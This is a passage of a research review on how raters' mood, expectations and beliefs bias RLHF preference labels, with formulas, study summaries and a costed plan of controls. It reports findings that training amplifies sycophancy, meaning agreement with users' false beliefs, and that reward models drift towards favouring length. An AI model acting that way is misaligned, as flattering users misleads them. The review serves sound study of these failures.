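Let λ be the strength of the penalty that keeps the trained language model close to the earlier one. For a model that reaches the ideal balance between score and penalty, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk show that a change of Δr in the score difference multiplies the odds of one reply against the other by

exp(Δr / λ)

Suppose the earlier model was equally likely to write either reply, and raters' strain has added 0.12 to the warm reply's score. If λ is 1, the odds of the warm reply rise by a factor of 1.13, and the trained model writes it 53% of the time, as often as the raters chose it. If λ is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of 3.3 and the share is 77%. If λ is 0.05, the share is 92%. These values of λ are only examples, but they show how a slight preference among raters can become a large bias in a model's replies.

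A weak penalty also enlarges real differences in quality. Suppose the plain reply deserves a lead of 0.5 and λ is 0.1. The model would write the warm reply 0.7% of the time without the bias and 2.2% of the time with it. The odds triple, but the model still nearly always writes the better reply. A bias of this size therefore matters mostly where answers are close in quality, as two sensible replies to a distressed user often are.

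### When a whole kind of answer becomes more common

A language model can write far more than two replies, so we also need to know when training makes a trait such as warmth more common overall. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) answers this for agreement with a user's false belief, and its algebra works for any trait that an answer either has or lacks.

Let p be the share of answers with the trait before training. Let M₁ be the average of exp(r/λ) over answers with the trait, where r is the reward score, and let M₀ be the same average over answers without it. At the ideal balance,

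new share − old share = p(1 − p)(M₁ − M₀) / M

where M is the average over all answers. The trait becomes more common if M₁ is larger than M₀. The factor p(1 − p) is close to zero when the model almost never, or almost always, shows the trait, so training has little to work with. Suppose every warm answer scores 0.12 higher than every plain one and λ is 0.1. A model that was warm in 20% of its answers becomes warm in 45%, but one that was warm in 1% reaches only 3%.

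With a strong penalty, the trait becomes more common if answers that have it score higher on average. If the penalty is weak, the exponential gives so much weight to the highest scores that a few exceptionally high-scoring answers can determine whether it does. The model could then agree with false beliefs more often even if corrections scored higher on average.

Shapira and colleagues also trace the gap in scores back to raters. The reward model can learn to favour a trait only from pairs in which one answer has it and the other doesn't. The gap depends on the raters' average log-odds of preferring the answer with the trait in those pairs, which can be negative even when the trait wins most of the pairs. Suppose raters prefer the answer that agrees with a false belief 55% of the time in nine pairs, but only 5% of the time in a tenth, where the belief is dangerous. The nine pairs contribute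 0.20 each and the tenth contributes −2.94, so the average is −0.11 and the reward model would favour corrections.

This result assumes that the Bradley-Terry model can fit the raters' preferences exactly. When it can't, Shapira and colleagues' proof guarantees that a bias will reach the reward model only if the bias is large enough compared with the fitting error. If all the relevant preferences lie between 10% and 90% and the fitted percentages are off by 2 points on average, the bias must exceed 0.02 / (0.1 × 0.9), or about 0.22. The estimate of 0.20 for an uncancelled mood is below that threshold, so such a bias could still reach the reward model but isn't guaranteed to.

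The researchers then tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, a language model wrote 64 answers that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. Next, the researchers had a language model write several answers and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers increased agreement with the mistake on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher, and reduced it on the others.

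The experiment supports the link between scores and behaviour, but it doesn't show where the scores came from, because the researchers did not examine the labels used to train those reward models. They conjecture that if raters favour agreement because they share the mistaken belief, the problem will be worse when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers.

### Reward models trained on swapped labels

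Wu deliberately swapped the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in a random 10, 20, 30 or 50% of the 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF. Wu then trained two reward models, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion, on each version and tested them on 8,552 pairs with their original labels.

Swapping 16.3% of labels halved the average score gap between chosen and rejected answers for the smaller model, and swapping 32.6% halved it for the larger one. Arithmetic gives a similar result for clear preferences. If 90% of raters prefer an answer and 16.3% of labels are swapped, the share of labels favoring that answer falls to 77% and the score difference falls from 2.2 to 1.2.

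Accuracy hardly changed. In the smaller model, it fell by 0.9 percentage points when 10% of labels were swapped and by 4.5 points when 30% were swapped. Accuracy depends only on which answer scores higher, and random swaps shrink most score differences without reversing them, so a developer who checks accuracy alone could miss a large loss of information.

Wu estimates that 10 to 15% of the labels in HH-RLHF were already inconsistent before the swaps were added. So although the retest estimate of q = 0.2 lies between the two halving points, it doesn't mean that inconsistent raters have halved the signal in existing reward models.

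The effect also depends on which labels change. Wu swapped the labels on either the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps or the 30% with the largest. In the smaller model, swapping the pairs with the smallest gaps changed the ranking of 40% of test pairs, compared with 23% for those with the largest. This is a reason to worry about passing moods, which should mostly affect close pairs. But Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, whereas a mood would reverse only some.

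Random errors can also produce a bias. In the smaller reward model, the correlation between an answer's length and its score rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them swapped. The model relied more on length as the labels became less informative. Mood could therefore contribute to a model that writes too much even if its effects cancel out across raters.

Wu tested how damaged labels affect the answers a language model gives. The language model wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and Wu kept the answer that a reward model scored highest. Wu then scored the chosen answers with a reward model trained on undamaged labels. On that model's scale, selection improved the answers by 0.335 points when the selecting model had also been trained on undamaged labels, and by almost nothing when half its labels had been swapped. But the scores from the model with swapped labels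 kept rising as it had more answers to choose from, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the answers were steadily improving.

The main experiment used only random swaps, so it doesn't show what a shared mood would do. A shared mood might be even harder to notice. Wu tested the reward models on undamaged labels, but developers usually test theirs on labels from the same raters who supplied the training data. As Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out, a reward model can agree well with those labels because it has learned the same bias.

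### Low, middle and high cases

The effect of raters' beliefs about an answer's subject is the hardest of the three to quantify. A rough substitute is the preference in HH-RLHF for answers that agree with the user's views, though these aren't the rater's own views. This preference is up to about 0.24 in log-odds after adjusting for other differences between the answers, and 0.36 without adjusting.

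Beliefs about a system's ability could have a much larger effect in some tasks. In the hypothetical game with a safe and a risky move, a wrong belief about the system shifted the log-odds by 1.0. The driving experiment by Dandekar and colleagues can't confirm such a figure, because it compared people's average answers over many pairs, and a difference between averages does not convert into a shift in a single label. The table therefore leaves out this kind of belief.

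The size of a bias can be judged against real differences between answers. When the model had ordinary instructions, participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* preferred answers written without their personal details in 41.9% of comparisons and answers written with them in 38.7%, a difference of 0.08 in log-odds. The gap grew to 0.35 when the model was told to use those details wherever possible. A bias of 0.04 would be too small to reverse either preference, while a bias of 0.2 could reverse the first but not the second.

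Each row below applies only to pairs in which the influence could favour one answer. "Middle" means a moderate set of assumptions, not the most likely value. The rows should not be added together, because more than one influence may affect the same labels and the effects may point in opposite directions.

| Influence | Case | Assumptions | Change in score difference | An even choice becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
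| Mood | Low | No effect after correction for publication bias, or all of it cancels | 0 | 50% |
| Mood | Middle | d = 0.11, nothing cancels, a fifth of labels affected | 0.04 | 51% |
| Mood | High | d = 0.15, nothing cancels, every label affected in the same direction | 0.27 | 57% |
| Expectancy | Low | No source labels, and raters can't guess the source | 0 | 50% |
| Expectancy | Middle | No source labels, but raters guess right three times out of four and react as readers of literary passages did | 0.14 | 53% |
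| Expectancy | High | Source labels on every pair, and raters react as crowd workers did to news summaries | 0.81 | 69% |
| Belief | Low | Opposing beliefs cancel, or raters ignore them | 0 | 50% |
| Belief | Middle | Raters favour their own views as much as HH-RLHF raters favoured the user's, after adjustment for other features | 0.24 | 56% |
| Belief | High | The same, using the unadjusted preference for agreement | 0.36 | 59% |

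## Controls and how well they work

A developer can control these influences while collecting labels, record enough to measure them, or try to correct the data afterwards. Prevention usually takes the least work. Deleting a model's name from a labelling page takes minutes, but if raters see the name, no later analysis can fully recover the labels they would have given without it.

### Changing what raters see

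Hiding which model wrote each response (blinding) removes the effect of a heading such as "new model". The evidence for blinding is good, because swapping authorship labels changed people's choices in large experiments, although none of those experiments used model names. Raters lose useful information when the source is evidence of accuracy, but this drawback is small because a developer can, for example, link to the medical guideline behind a claim without naming the model that made it.

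Raters may still recognise a model by its typeface or by how long its answers take to load, so both answers should appear in the same format after the same delay. At the end of a session, the developer can ask some raters to guess which model wrote each answer. If they guess right much more than half the time, some expectation about each model probably remains. Rewriting the answers to hide each model's style would remove part of what raters should judge.

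A developer can also hide the purpose of a comparison. Most raters know that their labels train a model, but the developer doesn't need to tell them which version it hopes will win. Knowing the purpose can affect people's answers. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people sometimes overrode their own judgments because they believed their answers would shape a learning system. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) used three student annotators who had no prior exposure to the study and were not told its topic. Nobody compared their 10,800 judgments with those of informed annotators, so we don't know how much bias this prevented.

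Randomising which answer appears on the left, or first, prevents raters' bias towards one position from favouring one model. It doesn't correct individual labels, but it takes almost no effort.

Asking raters to choose between two answers, instead of rating each separately, removes any shift that mood adds equally to both ratings. This argument is mainly algebraic, since no experiment has compared the two formats among raters in different moods. A comparison takes longer than a rating because the rater has to read two answers, and it doesn't show whether both are bad. A "both are bad" button would show this, but pressing it means judging the answers against an absolute standard, so a gloomy rater may press it more often.

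### What raters are told and taught

When raters compare the first steps of an AI agent's plans, accurate information about the agent's abilities could correct a wrong belief. People who watched a simulated car drive well gave different labels from people who watched it crash, but nobody has tested whether accurate information makes labels more accurate. A developer could tell raters, without naming the agent, that it completes similar tasks in eight out of ten attempts. That figure has to come from testing, and it will go out of date as training improves the agent. Raters judging a finished poem don't need this information, and it could create an expectation.

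Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested whether people can learn to apply a chosen criterion. Participants compared short routes in a delivery game. The vehicle loses 1 point for each move, and gains 1 for a coin and 50 for reaching its destination. One group learned to count the points scored on each route, a second learned to judge how good the decisions were, and a third had no such training. With ten people per group and 50 pairs each, both trained groups followed their criterion more closely than the untrained group did (p < 0.01).

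When participants learned a criterion in this game and then tried to apply it in a different one, only point counting carried over. The researchers suspect that the harder criterion tired people out, and participants who learned it did report more trouble focusing. Following a criterion also didn't guarantee a better result, since the reward functions learned from the point-counters' labels performed comparatively poorly in the original game.

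Changing the question is easier than training people, but its effects were small and sometimes unexpected. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved choices slightly in the intended direction. Asking "Which path do you prefer to start with?" significantly moved choices towards an unintended criterion in a version of the game with random teleports. Each group had only nine or ten people, so developers should pilot a new question on their own task.

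None of this work tested mood. Forgas's theory predicts that a definite goal protects a judgment from mood, so a specific criterion might help. In the example of the user who has lost a job, "prefer the reply that suggests how to start the conversation" gives the rater something to look for, while "prefer the more comforting reply" makes the rater rely on their own feelings.

A developer could also remind raters that a bad mood may have nothing to do with the answers they are rating. This takes only one sentence, but the evidence for such reminders is weak and they can backfire, so they need testing before routine use.

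### Breaks and distressing material

Labels change over a working day, but none of the studies described here randomly assigned breaks to preference raters. A ten-minute paid break in every hour adds 20% to the labour cost of each label. A company could measure the benefit by randomly giving some raters a break after one hour and others after two, then comparing how often each group misses a planted error, such as a drug dose ten times too high.

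Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk argue that psychological support, fair pay and limits on distressing content may improve the data as well as protect workers. The benefit to workers is reason enough to provide these measures, even if the labels do not improve. Limiting each person's exposure does not reduce the total amount of distressing material, so more people will see some of it. Spreading it evenly also prevents one team from judging nearly all the prompts about abuse in a single bad week.

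### Records worth keeping

A useful record of each label includes an anonymous rater number, a session number, the time, the positions of the answers, the subject of the prompt and the version of the instructions. An analyst can use these to work out how long the rater had been working and how many recent prompts were distressing. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk also suggest looking for sudden changes in the labels when a company revises its instructions or a vendor changes its policies. If a drift in the labels disappears after accounting for the subject, model version and instructions, the case for an effect of rater state is weaker. Something unrecorded could still be the cause of any drift that remains.

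Measuring mood requires a direct question, such as "How do you feel right now?", with answers from 1 (very bad) to 7 (very good). The question takes seconds to answer, but it may change how mood affects the labels. According to feelings-as-information theory, raters who have just noticed their bad mood may discount it when judging responses. To test for this, the developer can ask at the start of some randomly chosen sessions and at the end of the others, then compare the labels. Raters may claim to be cheerful if they fear losing work, so the question should be optional and supervisors should not see individual answers.

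Showing raters some pairs again in a later session measures test-retest agreement. The repeats should reverse the order of the two answers, as Qiu and colleagues did. Qiu and colleagues also included pairs of identical answers, which received the maximum similarity score in 46 of 48 ratings. In a preference task, identical pairs would reveal raters who always choose the same side. Checks like this mainly catch carelessness, and Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistent ratings persist even among people who pass attention checks.

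With 500 repeated pairs and agreement of about 70%, the margin of error is 4 percentage points, which is enough to monitor overall stability but less useful for studying mood. If the rater's mood had changed for half of the pairs, agreement would have to differ by about 12 points between the two halves for the developer to have a good chance of detecting the effect. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that testing everything would be expensive but argue that a small subset can still help. They also say it is unknown whether removing or discounting inconsistent labels improves a reward model.

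### Why agreement can't reveal a shared bias

Many projects treat agreement between raters as proof of quality, but agreement can rise when a shared mood makes the labels less accurate. Suppose raters in an ordinary state would choose the warm reply half the time. Two raters picked at random would then agree on 50% of pairs (0.5² + 0.5²). If a stressful month leads the whole team to choose the warm reply 70% of the time, agreement rises to 58% (0.7² + 0.3²).

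Raters can agree almost perfectly and still share a bias. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), the ratings of nine people had an average correlation of 0.967, so random differences between them are unlikely to explain why AI judges disagreed with them. But the correlation would have been the same if all nine had rated every item one point too high.

To find a shared bias, a developer needs labels from people who don't share its cause. The developer could send the same few hundred pairs to two vendors, to raters on different days and to a sample of ordinary users. A difference between the groups shows that something is affecting the labels, but not which group is right.

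Spreading the work also reduces the bias itself. If each team's shared mood typically moves its results by 3 percentage points in a random direction, the average of nine equally sized teams is typically off by only 1 point. Extra raters from the same team help much less, as the Kish formula shows. Since a reward model learns from many pairs, the developer doesn't have to buy nine labels for each one. It is usually enough to assign pairs to teams and days at random, so that the labels for one kind of answer don't all come from the same team in the same week. Spreading the work doesn't remove a bias that every team shares, such as one caused by misleading instructions.

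### A regression that looks for mood

With these records, an analyst can estimate whether mood changes the importance of a feature such as warmth:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = q + c + (t + s + g·m)·Δ

P is the chance that the rater chooses the answer on the left, and Δ is that answer's warmth minus the warmth of the answer on the right. The other terms are:

- q, the left answer's lead among typical raters in their usual mood
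- c, the advantage of being on the left
- t, how much more this rater likes warmth than other raters do
- s, any further change in the weight of warmth during this session
- m, the rater's reported mood minus that rater's own average
- g, the change in the weight of warmth for each point of mood

The product g·m corresponds to b in the earlier formula for comparisons. A regression on single ratings would also need a separate term for each rater and session to account for the common shift.

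Suppose g is −0.1, so raters give warmth more weight when they are in a bad mood. If the left answer is warmer by 0.8 and the rater's mood is two points below usual, the log-odds of choosing that answer rise by 0.16, which raises an even chance to 54%. To correct for mood, the analyst sets m, the rater's mood relative to their usual mood, to zero and recalculates the probabilities.

Measuring mood relative to each rater's own average separates a gloomy day from a gloomy person. But a rater who is always exhausted has an m of zero, so the correction leaves that bias in place. Mood may also vary with the time of day or the subject of the prompts, so each of these needs its own term multiplied by Δ. If half the variation in the mood answers is measurement error, the estimate of g will be about half its true size. The number of sessions matters more than the number of labels, because a session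 with 100 labels has only one mood score. Estimating q properly requires several raters per pair. A developer with one label per pair could use the reward model's score difference instead, although that difference may already include some of the bias.

### Finding and discounting suspect labels

Some methods look for biased labels without any information about the rater. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, estimate how a reward model's errors on a small set of trusted labels would change if one training label counted slightly more:

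influence = −vᵀ H⁻¹ u

Here u measures how the penalty on that training label changes with the model's parameters, v measures the same for the total penalty on the trusted labels, and H measures how sharply the training penalty curves. A positive influence means that giving the label more weight would make the model worse on the trusted set.

The researchers took 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF data and reversed some labels to favour longer answers (6.56% of labels) or more sycophantic ones (4.17%). Given a random pair of one reversed and one unreversed label, the method gave the reversed label the higher influence 80% of the time for length and 71% for sycophancy. Guessing would achieve 50%, and the other scoring methods reached about 60%.

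Min and colleagues also used the method to look for a bias towards length in the original labels. Reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious labels to be wrong, compared with 13 in a random sample of 100, so reviewing the most suspicious labels finds errors more than three times as fast. But the reviewers judged 38 of the suspicious labels to be correct and 15 to be ties, so automatically reversing all 100 would have corrected 47 labels and made 38 correct ones wrong.

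As few as 50 trusted labels can be enough, but they must suit both the bias and the data. When the researchers used trusted labels from a different dataset, the figure fell from 80% to 62%. For mood, a developer would need trusted choices between warm and plain replies, perhaps from rested raters on several days. Even then, the method could only find labels that favour warmth more than the trusted raters did. It couldn't distinguish a rater in a low mood from one who usually prefers kind replies.

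Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, reduce the weight of suspect labels instead of reviewing them. They multiply the score difference in the Bradley-Terry model by a number β, which is different for each label:

β = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

D is an AI judge's estimate of the probability that the choice was biased. The developer sets the threshold θ and the steepness k. If θ is 0.5 and k is 10, a label with a D of 0.2 gets a β of 0.95 and counts almost fully, while one with a D of 0.8 gets a β of 0.05 and hardly counts.

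They tested this on questions designed to trigger known errors of reasoning, such as judging that a woman is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. In the main test, three-quarters of the simulated labels favoured the biased answer and a quarter favoured the correct one. A language model answered correctly 42.4% of the time before training on these labels, 1.8% after ordinary training on them, and 67.6% after training with the adjusted weights.

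The gain depended on how well the AI judge recognised each type of bias. For the 21 types that the judge recognised at least 85% of the time, accuracy was more than 80 percentage points higher than with ordinary training. For the four types on which the judge's accuracy was below 55%, the gain was at most one point.

A rater's mood is much harder for the judge to detect than an error of reasoning, because the judge has only the text and neither reply to the unemployed user is incorrect. A judge instructed to treat warmth as a possible source of bias might halve the weight of every label that favours the warm reply. A real 60% preference for warmth would then count as 43%, so the correction would introduce a new bias. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism when an AI model overrules what people said they preferred. The risk is greater for questions of taste, which have no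 correct answer to check against.

### Assigning work by mood

In the master's thesis *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (University of Coimbra), Mortágua (2025) proposes giving each item to the annotator expected to do best, based on past accuracy, mood and fatigue. In tests on five datasets, this method produced about 37% or 42% more correct annotations than choosing by past accuracy alone, depending on how strongly fatigue reduced accuracy.

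Mortágua simulated the annotators and assumed that each extra point of mood on a ten-point scale raises their accuracy by 6%. This is a cautious estimate, set below the effects found in other tasks, such as telephone sales and adding two-digit numbers. Mortágua also assumed the penalties for fatigue, 2% or 4% at each step. The program that chose the annotators used the same rules that determined their mistakes, so it was bound to do well. The results show how much such a system could gain if the rules were true, and Mortágua calls for tests with real annotators.

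Even if cheerful people make fewer mistakes, the proposal doesn't suit preference labels. Giving most of the work to people in good moods would make the pool's mood more uniform, so if a good mood raises the ratings of some responses more than others, that effect would no longer cancel out. It could also favour less careful reading, if happy people rely more on general impressions. Random assignment is cheaper, avoids both problems, and spares workers the pupil and heart-rate monitoring that the thesis suggests for future systems.

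### Whether AI judges avoid the problem

An AI judge's verdicts aren't affected by a bad day outside work, and they can be more repeatable than a person's. In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), people and an AI model assessed the same 50 research papers twice, and the model's assessments changed less. The study warns that a model can repeat the same bias every time.

AI judges also agree with one another more than people do. In *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two AI judges reached exactly the same verdict on 82% of comparisons between research ideas, while human annotators did so on 44%. The AI judges had opposite preferences on 7% of comparisons and the human annotators on 10%, so most of the disagreement among people involved ties.

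Model judges still vary in their judgments. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that a model asked the same question repeatedly was 86% consistent with itself at a setting that allows some randomness, and that different models agreed 76% of the time. Averaging over repeated trials did not remove a preference for the answer shown first, so it helps to ask the judge in both orders rather than repeat the same one.

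AI judges can also miss what users want. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, they were far more likely than users to favour answers that used personal details. An AI judge correctly predicted 59.6% of users' clear preferences, compared with 72.8% for a reward model trained on other users' choices. Like human raters, AI judges react to authorship labels, so the labels need to be hidden from them too.

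A judge trained on human preferences may pass on a bias from its own raters to other models. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that GPT-4o supplied preference ratings for Tulu 3. If strained raters had made GPT-4o favour unconditional validation, Tulu 3 could have learned the same bias without any data directly from those raters. Nobody has shown that this happened, but if it did, the original cause would be very hard to trace.

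An AI judge may be more useful as a fixed reference than as a replacement for human raters. Suppose people choose the warm reply 50% of the time one week and 56% the next, while the same version of an AI judge chooses it 48% of the time in both weeks. The replies probably haven't changed, so the developer should look for a change in the raters or their instructions. This comparison works even if the judge is biased, as long as its bias stays the same.

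### The missing experiment

None of these controls can show whether mood changes preference labels at all. An experiment could, by randomly assigning raters to describe a happy or a sad event from their own lives, supposedly for a separate study. They would then choose between warm and plain replies that contain the same facts and are about equally long. In a pilot, raters in an ordinary mood should choose each kind about half the time.

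Each rater would make ten pairwise choices and give ten single ratings, using different prompts for the two formats so that nobody repeats an earlier verdict from memory. Half the raters would start with the choices and half with the ratings, because the mood may fade. The position of the replies in each pair would be random. To check that the writing task works, a small separate group would report its mood afterward. The main participants would not be asked, because the question could draw their attention to how they feel.

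Collecting both scores and choices separates the possible effects. If sad raters score both kinds of reply lower by the same amount but make the same choices as happy raters, mood causes only a common shift. If sad raters choose the warm reply more or less often than happy raters do, mood causes a differential shift. If the writing task changed raters' moods but neither scores nor choices differ between the groups, any effect is too small for the experiment to detect.

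The number of comparisons needed in each group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of happy and sad raters' choices that favour the warm reply. The first two numbers give an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. For 50% and 55%, n is about 1,600. For 50% and 51%, it is about 39,000.

These figures assume that every choice is independent, but ten choices by one person partly reflect that person's taste. With an assumed correlation of 0.05 between those choices, the sample must be 1.45 times as large. The table also assumes half-hour sessions at $14 an hour, the rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, and leaves out platform fees.

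| Shift to detect | Independent comparisons per group | Allowing for repeated raters | Raters in both groups | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1,600 | 2,300 | 460 | $3,200 |
| 3 points | 4,300 | 6,300 | 1,260 | $8,800 |
| 1 point | 39,000 | 57,000 | 11,400 | $80,000 |

Even the smallest version of the experiment would be informative, because everyone in it has an induced mood, whereas the earlier estimate assumed that a strong mood affects only a fifth of ordinary labels. A 5-point difference in the experiment would therefore mean a shift of about 1 point in a normal dataset. If the experiment found no difference, a shift of even 1 point in a normal dataset would be unlikely, because the experiment's margin of error is about 3.5 points.

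Testing the controls for mood would take more data. To find out whether a reminder halves a 5-point effect, researchers would need about 12,500 independent comparisons in each of four groups (happy or sad, with or without the reminder). Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest experiments that induce stress, but say these need ethical review because they could retraumatise people.

### What to buy first

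At 90 seconds each and $14 an hour, 10,000 comparisons take 250 hours and cost $3,500. Hiding model names, randomising positions, assigning pairs to raters at random and saving session records require some programming but hardly any extra labelling time. These controls should come first because they are cheap and because source labels, such as model names, have the largest measured effects of any influence that a developer can simply remove. Pairwise choice should also come first when the developer doesn't need an absolute score.

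Repeating 5% of the pairs in later sessions would add $175 to the cost, and asking about mood at each session would add a few dollars. Both are worth adding next, along with a small set of pairs sent to every vendor. Hourly breaks would add $700. A second label for every pair would add $3,500 and is worth paying for mainly when it comes from a different team.

The smallest mood experiment costs nearly as much as this whole dataset, so it should be paid for by a company that buys millions of labels, not by a single small project. The company could spare others the expense by publishing the result. Until someone finds a differential shift, developers have little reason to pay for reminders about mood, mood-based assignment or software that gives less weight to labels from raters who might have been unhappy.
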